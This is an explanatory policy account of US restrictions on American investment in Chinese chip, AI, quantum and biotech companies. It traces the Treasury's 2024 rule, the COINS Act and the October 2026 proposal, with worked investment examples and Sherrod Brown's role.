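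The Treasury expected few deals to qualify. PitchBook, a commercial database, showed American investors making about 106 investments a year in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies from 2021 to 2023. Because the data were incomplete, the Treasury tripled that number for its estimate. It put the total cost of compliance at $3.5 million to $8.3 million a year, excluding any profits investors lose on deals they cannot make.

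### One investment under both sets of rules

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $20 million for a tenth of a private company in Beijing that is training a general-purpose AI model for office work. The company has no military customers and is not on any blacklist.

| Operations used in training | Senate's 2023 text | Treasury's final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | Notify the Treasury at least 14 days before closing; the deal may proceed | Notify the Treasury within 30 days after closing; the deal may proceed |
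| 2 × 10²⁵ | Same as above | Prohibited |

The Senate's text contained no computing threshold, so both deals would have required the same notice, assuming the Treasury defined the AI sector to include this company. Under the final rule, the fund may not buy into the company with the larger model. If it did, it could face a civil fine of up to $40 million and an order to sell its stake.

Under the Senate's text, officials would have known about the deal involving the smaller model two weeks before it closed and could at least have raised concerns with the fund. Under the Treasury's rule, they may not hear of it until a month after it closes.

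If the company had trained the smaller model mainly on biological sequences, the final rule would prohibit the investment. If it had used fewer than 10²³ operations, the fund would not have to report the investment, unless the model was meant for one of the listed uses.

### The second attempt at a law

Biden's order was easier to undo than a statute. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Biden renewed this one in August 2024, but his successor would make the next decision and could revoke the order at any time. The Treasury could also amend or withdraw its regulations. A president could also expand the program, a danger Toomey had raised in 2022. Adding a country required only a change to the order's annex.

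If it had become law, the Senate's 2023 text would have solved only part of this problem. A later president could still have ended the bans by revoking the order, though investors would still have had to report deals. By the end of 2024, Cornyn and Casey had moved toward the Treasury's design and wanted bans as well as notification. With Dan Sullivan, Republican of Alaska, they introduced a Senate bill, *To prohibit and require notifications with respect to certain investments*, which included both and covered only China. The Senate referred it to Brown's committee, where it died when that Congress ended.

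The annual defense bill offered a better chance for legislation. The Senate's package of amendments for the fiscal 2025 bill included an outbound investment measure, but the House was still divided. In October 2024, members were looking for a compromise between rules for whole sectors and sanctions on named companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *McCaul Welcomes Treasury’s Final Rule on Outbound Investment* (2024). Fox News reported that McHenry remained skeptical of the sector approach.

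The final defense bill left the measure out. In *Outbound Investment Transparency*, a Senate speech on December 16, Cornyn (2024) blamed the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, but did not explain Jeffries's objection. Cornyn said House Speaker Mike Johnson and Schumer had promised to put the measure in the year-end government funding bill.

In his speech, Cornyn put American investment in Chinese AI at $221 billion and presented it as part of the market value of American holdings at the end of 2020. Casey's puzzling 2023 figure for the same investment was therefore probably a total built up over many years. Much of it may have been in publicly traded shares, which the Treasury's rule mostly doesn't cover.

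Leaders of both parties included outbound investment rules in the funding bill they released on December 17. The next day, President-elect Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill, which contained many unrelated measures, and House Republicans abandoned it. Congress then passed a much shorter version without the investment rules.

There is little evidence that Brown took part in this second attempt. He had lost his seat in November but remained chairman until the new Congress began. Cornyn's December 16 speech did not mention him, and Brown did not sponsor the new bill. He was also not among the seven senators the Congressional Record lists as submitting the 2023 amendment (Cornyn, Casey, Sullivan, Debbie Stabenow, Kevin Cramer, John Fetterman and Pete Ricketts). When White House officials announced the Treasury's final rule, they praised Casey, Cornyn and five House members, but not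 Brown, for their leadership on the issue. Brown's staff may have helped negotiate the December text, since his committee had authority over the subject, but no public record shows that they did.

When Trump took office on January 20, 2025, the Treasury program had been in force for eighteen days, and he could end it by executive order.

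## The law passed without Brown, and Brown's return, 2025 to 2026

Trump kept the Treasury program. In a February 2025 investment policy, he told the Treasury to consider extending the restrictions to biotechnology, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

Brown had left the Senate in January 2025, after losing the November 2024 election to the Republican Bernie Moreno by 50.1 percent to 46.5 percent. Scott became chairman of the Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts succeeded Brown as its senior Democrat. Casey, who had sponsored outbound investment bills since 2020, lost his seat in the same election.

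### From the FIGHT China Act to the COINS Act

In March 2025, senators introduced the Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act, which Scott and Warren both backed. Scott had not sponsored the 2023 bill and had missed the vote on the amendment, so this was a clearer commitment than he had made before.

Congress debated several such bills and settled on the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, according to WireScreen's *The COINS Act and the New Era of Outbound Investment Controls*. Lawmakers put it in the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

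The act combines the Senate's 2023 text with Biden's program:

| | Senate's 2023 text | Treasury's 2024 rule | COINS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a covered deal | Notice only | Notice or ban | Notice or ban |
| Technologies | Chips, AI, quantum, hypersonics, satellite communications, networked laser scanners | Chips, AI, quantum | Chips, AI, quantum, supercomputing, hypersonics; the Treasury may add others |
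| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | China | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro |
| Legal basis | Would have been a statute | Executive order | Statute |

The act kept the 2023 text's longer list of countries, its coverage of hypersonics, and its notification requirement, which is written into the Defense Production Act. It dropped satellite communications and laser scanners as named fields. The power to ban deals and most of the working definitions came from Biden's order. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) found the act's definition of covered transactions essentially identical to the Treasury's. The coverage of supercomputing is only partly new, because the 2024 rule already banned investment in very powerful supercomputers as part of its chip restrictions.

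A president can no longer end the program by revoking an order, but the bans may still be less secure than the notification requirements. According to Freshfields' *New Outbound Investment Legislation and FAQs*, the act requires notification but only authorizes the Treasury to prohibit deals. If this reading is correct, a later administration could drop the bans by writing new rules. However, the Treasury's press release, reposted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), says the law directs the Treasury to issue both kinds of rule.

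Congress also authorized up to $150 million to run the program. But the Treasury was requesting less than $10 million and seven new employees in its budget at the time, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Rosen had asked for more in 2024.

### Why it passed this time

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* credits the House select committee on China with driving the act. The committee is only part of the explanation, because its chairman had pushed for investment restrictions in 2023 and failed.

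McHenry, the most likely obstacle in 2023, had also left Congress, and French Hill of Arkansas now chaired the House Financial Services Committee. The program had been running for almost a year, so members were no longer voting on whether to create a new bureaucracy. President Trump wanted to keep it. In December 2024 he had helped sink the funding bill that carried the outbound rules, but a year later his administration was enforcing them.

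Freshfields judged the changes from the existing rules largely favorable to investors, depending on how the Treasury carried them out. For example, the act exempts banks that hold shares briefly while underwriting a sale, and it may exempt an investment in a company that does listed work if the money is for something else. It also requires a process for asking the Treasury confidentially whether a proposed deal is covered, according to Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025).

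Trump's support and the change in the House probably mattered most, since the Senate had already backed a notification requirement overwhelmingly in 2023.

### Scott's comparison with Brown

In its 2025 review, Scott's Senate Banking Committee said it had passed more legislation and "held more committee activity" in under a year than Brown had in "his 6 years atop the Committee." The six-year figure is wrong because Brown was chairman for four years. He had been the senior Democrat for the six years before that, while Republicans ran the committee.

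The part about legislation is plausible. The committee rarely held markups under Brown, and at its first markup under Scott, in March 2025, it approved a bill on bank regulation. "Committee activity" is too vague to check, since it could include hearings, nominations or letters, and the review gives no totals for Brown for comparison.

The two men also worked under different conditions. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025, while Brown faced a Republican House for his last two years as chairman. The comparison does not measure their work on outbound investment, because the COINS Act became law through the defense bill, the route that Casey and Cornyn had tried while Brown was chairman.

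### The proposed rule of October 2026

The act gave the Treasury until March 13, 2027, to issue final rules. On October 22, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent released a proposal. Comments are due on December 7, 2026, and the existing rules stay in force until the final rules replace them. The new rules would not apply to past deals.

The US Treasury's proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reports about 100 notifications of chip and AI investments in the program's first 21 months. That is roughly 57 a year, about half the yearly number of investments the Treasury found in PitchBook before the program began. Some of those investments would now be banned and others may never have been made, so the gap does not show that investors are hiding deals. But the Treasury says it has been watching investments that may have been prohibited or that nobody reported.

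It has fined at least one investor. In July 2026, an American company paid a $200,000 fine for failing to report a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics firm, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

The Treasury's proposal would remove the computing thresholds for AI systems and the tests based on a system's use. It would ban investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system," according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The term means AI, not machines that surpass people. Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in an executive order on September 29, and the Treasury adopted the new term, as Stan (2026) reports in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*.

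The definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, according to Rhodium Group. Rhodium says the Treasury abandoned thresholds because the technology is advancing too fast for advanced models to be identified by any single number.

In the earlier example, the American fund could not buy its $20 million stake in the Beijing company, no matter how little computing power the company had used to train its model.

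**Biotechnology.** Congress did not list this field, but the act lets the Treasury add technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment. The proposal would ban investment in companies that, among other things:

- use biological systems to make drugs, vaccines, biofuels, explosives or certain dangerous agents and toxins;
- develop or produce brain-computer interfaces;
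- make certain biomanufacturing equipment.

Wiley quotes the Treasury's reasons, which include biological weapons and "harm to U.S. supply chain security." The supply chain reason is closer to Brown's thinking than anything in Biden's order.

**Chips.** The ban would also cover radiation-hardened chips, some optical parts for data centers, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. Investors would have to report stakes in companies that make, test or assemble any other chips.

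The proposal would cover a company outside China if a Chinese person or body could direct its management, whether through shares or by contract. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an investment by Benchmark Capital, an American venture firm, in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. Rhodium thinks the Treasury wants to avoid repeating that problem. The proposal would also require American executives at foreign companies to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. At present they only have to keep out of prohibited deals.

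The law would also prohibit a deal that otherwise needs only a notice if the company involved or one of its affiliates is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies.

The rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000 and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The fined company's $92,500 deal would exceed that minimum and would presumably be banned outright because the target worked on AI.

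### Arguments over the proposal

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, told the Associated Press that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can." Bauerle Danzman made a similar argument to Brown's committee in 2022. It is a good reason to restrict some AI investments, but not enough to justify a Treasury ban on all of them.

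A flat ban does have advantages. The Treasury would no longer have to prove how a company trained its model or who would use it, and investors would have to establish fewer technical facts.

But the ban would also stop Americans from investing in a Chinese company whose software schedules deliveries, the kind of result that Strayer, the technology industry's witness, had warned against in 2022. The Treasury would no longer receive reports on the smaller AI deals that the current rule allows, because those deals would be banned.

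For biotechnology, the Treasury proposed broad bans, mostly without technical limits, and seems to have skipped the information-gathering stage. Rhodium had expected it to start with notices, so that it could study the risks, and to ban at most a few niches with clear military uses.

Rhodium also warns that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research that European competitors could still invest in, and that foreign firms might come to see American executives and investors as a liability. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, as Wolf had urged for export controls in 2023.

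Lawyers have focused on the compliance burden. Jason Chipman of WilmerHale said companies would need "more substantial compliance programs to manage risk." Firms like his sell compliance advice, but the broader definition of a Chinese-controlled company does give investors more to investigate.

The additional countries may matter less than their number suggests, because sanctions already kept most American money out of them and the Treasury says Venezuela does not currently meet the definition. Russia may be the exception, because Trump waived sanctions on it after a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin, days before the proposal came out. A president can lift sanctions more easily than he can change a list that Congress wrote, so the COINS Act could keep some investments off limits even after sanctions end.

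### Brown's election in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Brown defeated Jon Husted, the Republican whom Ohio's governor had appointed to JD Vance's seat when Vance became vice president. CBS News projected the result that night in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Brown led 48.5 percent to 46.6 percent with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted.

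Brown won the last two years of Vance's term, which ends in January 2029. Stevenson's account of the race focused on dissatisfaction with Trump and worries about the economy, and described Brown as known for his positions on labor and manufacturing.

Republicans went into the election with a 53–47 majority, and Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to take control. Even with a Democratic majority, Brown would not necessarily chair the Banking Committee again, because Senate parties usually choose chairs by committee seniority and Warren is now the committee's senior Democrat. But Brown should be in the Senate by March 2027, the Treasury's deadline for the final rule.
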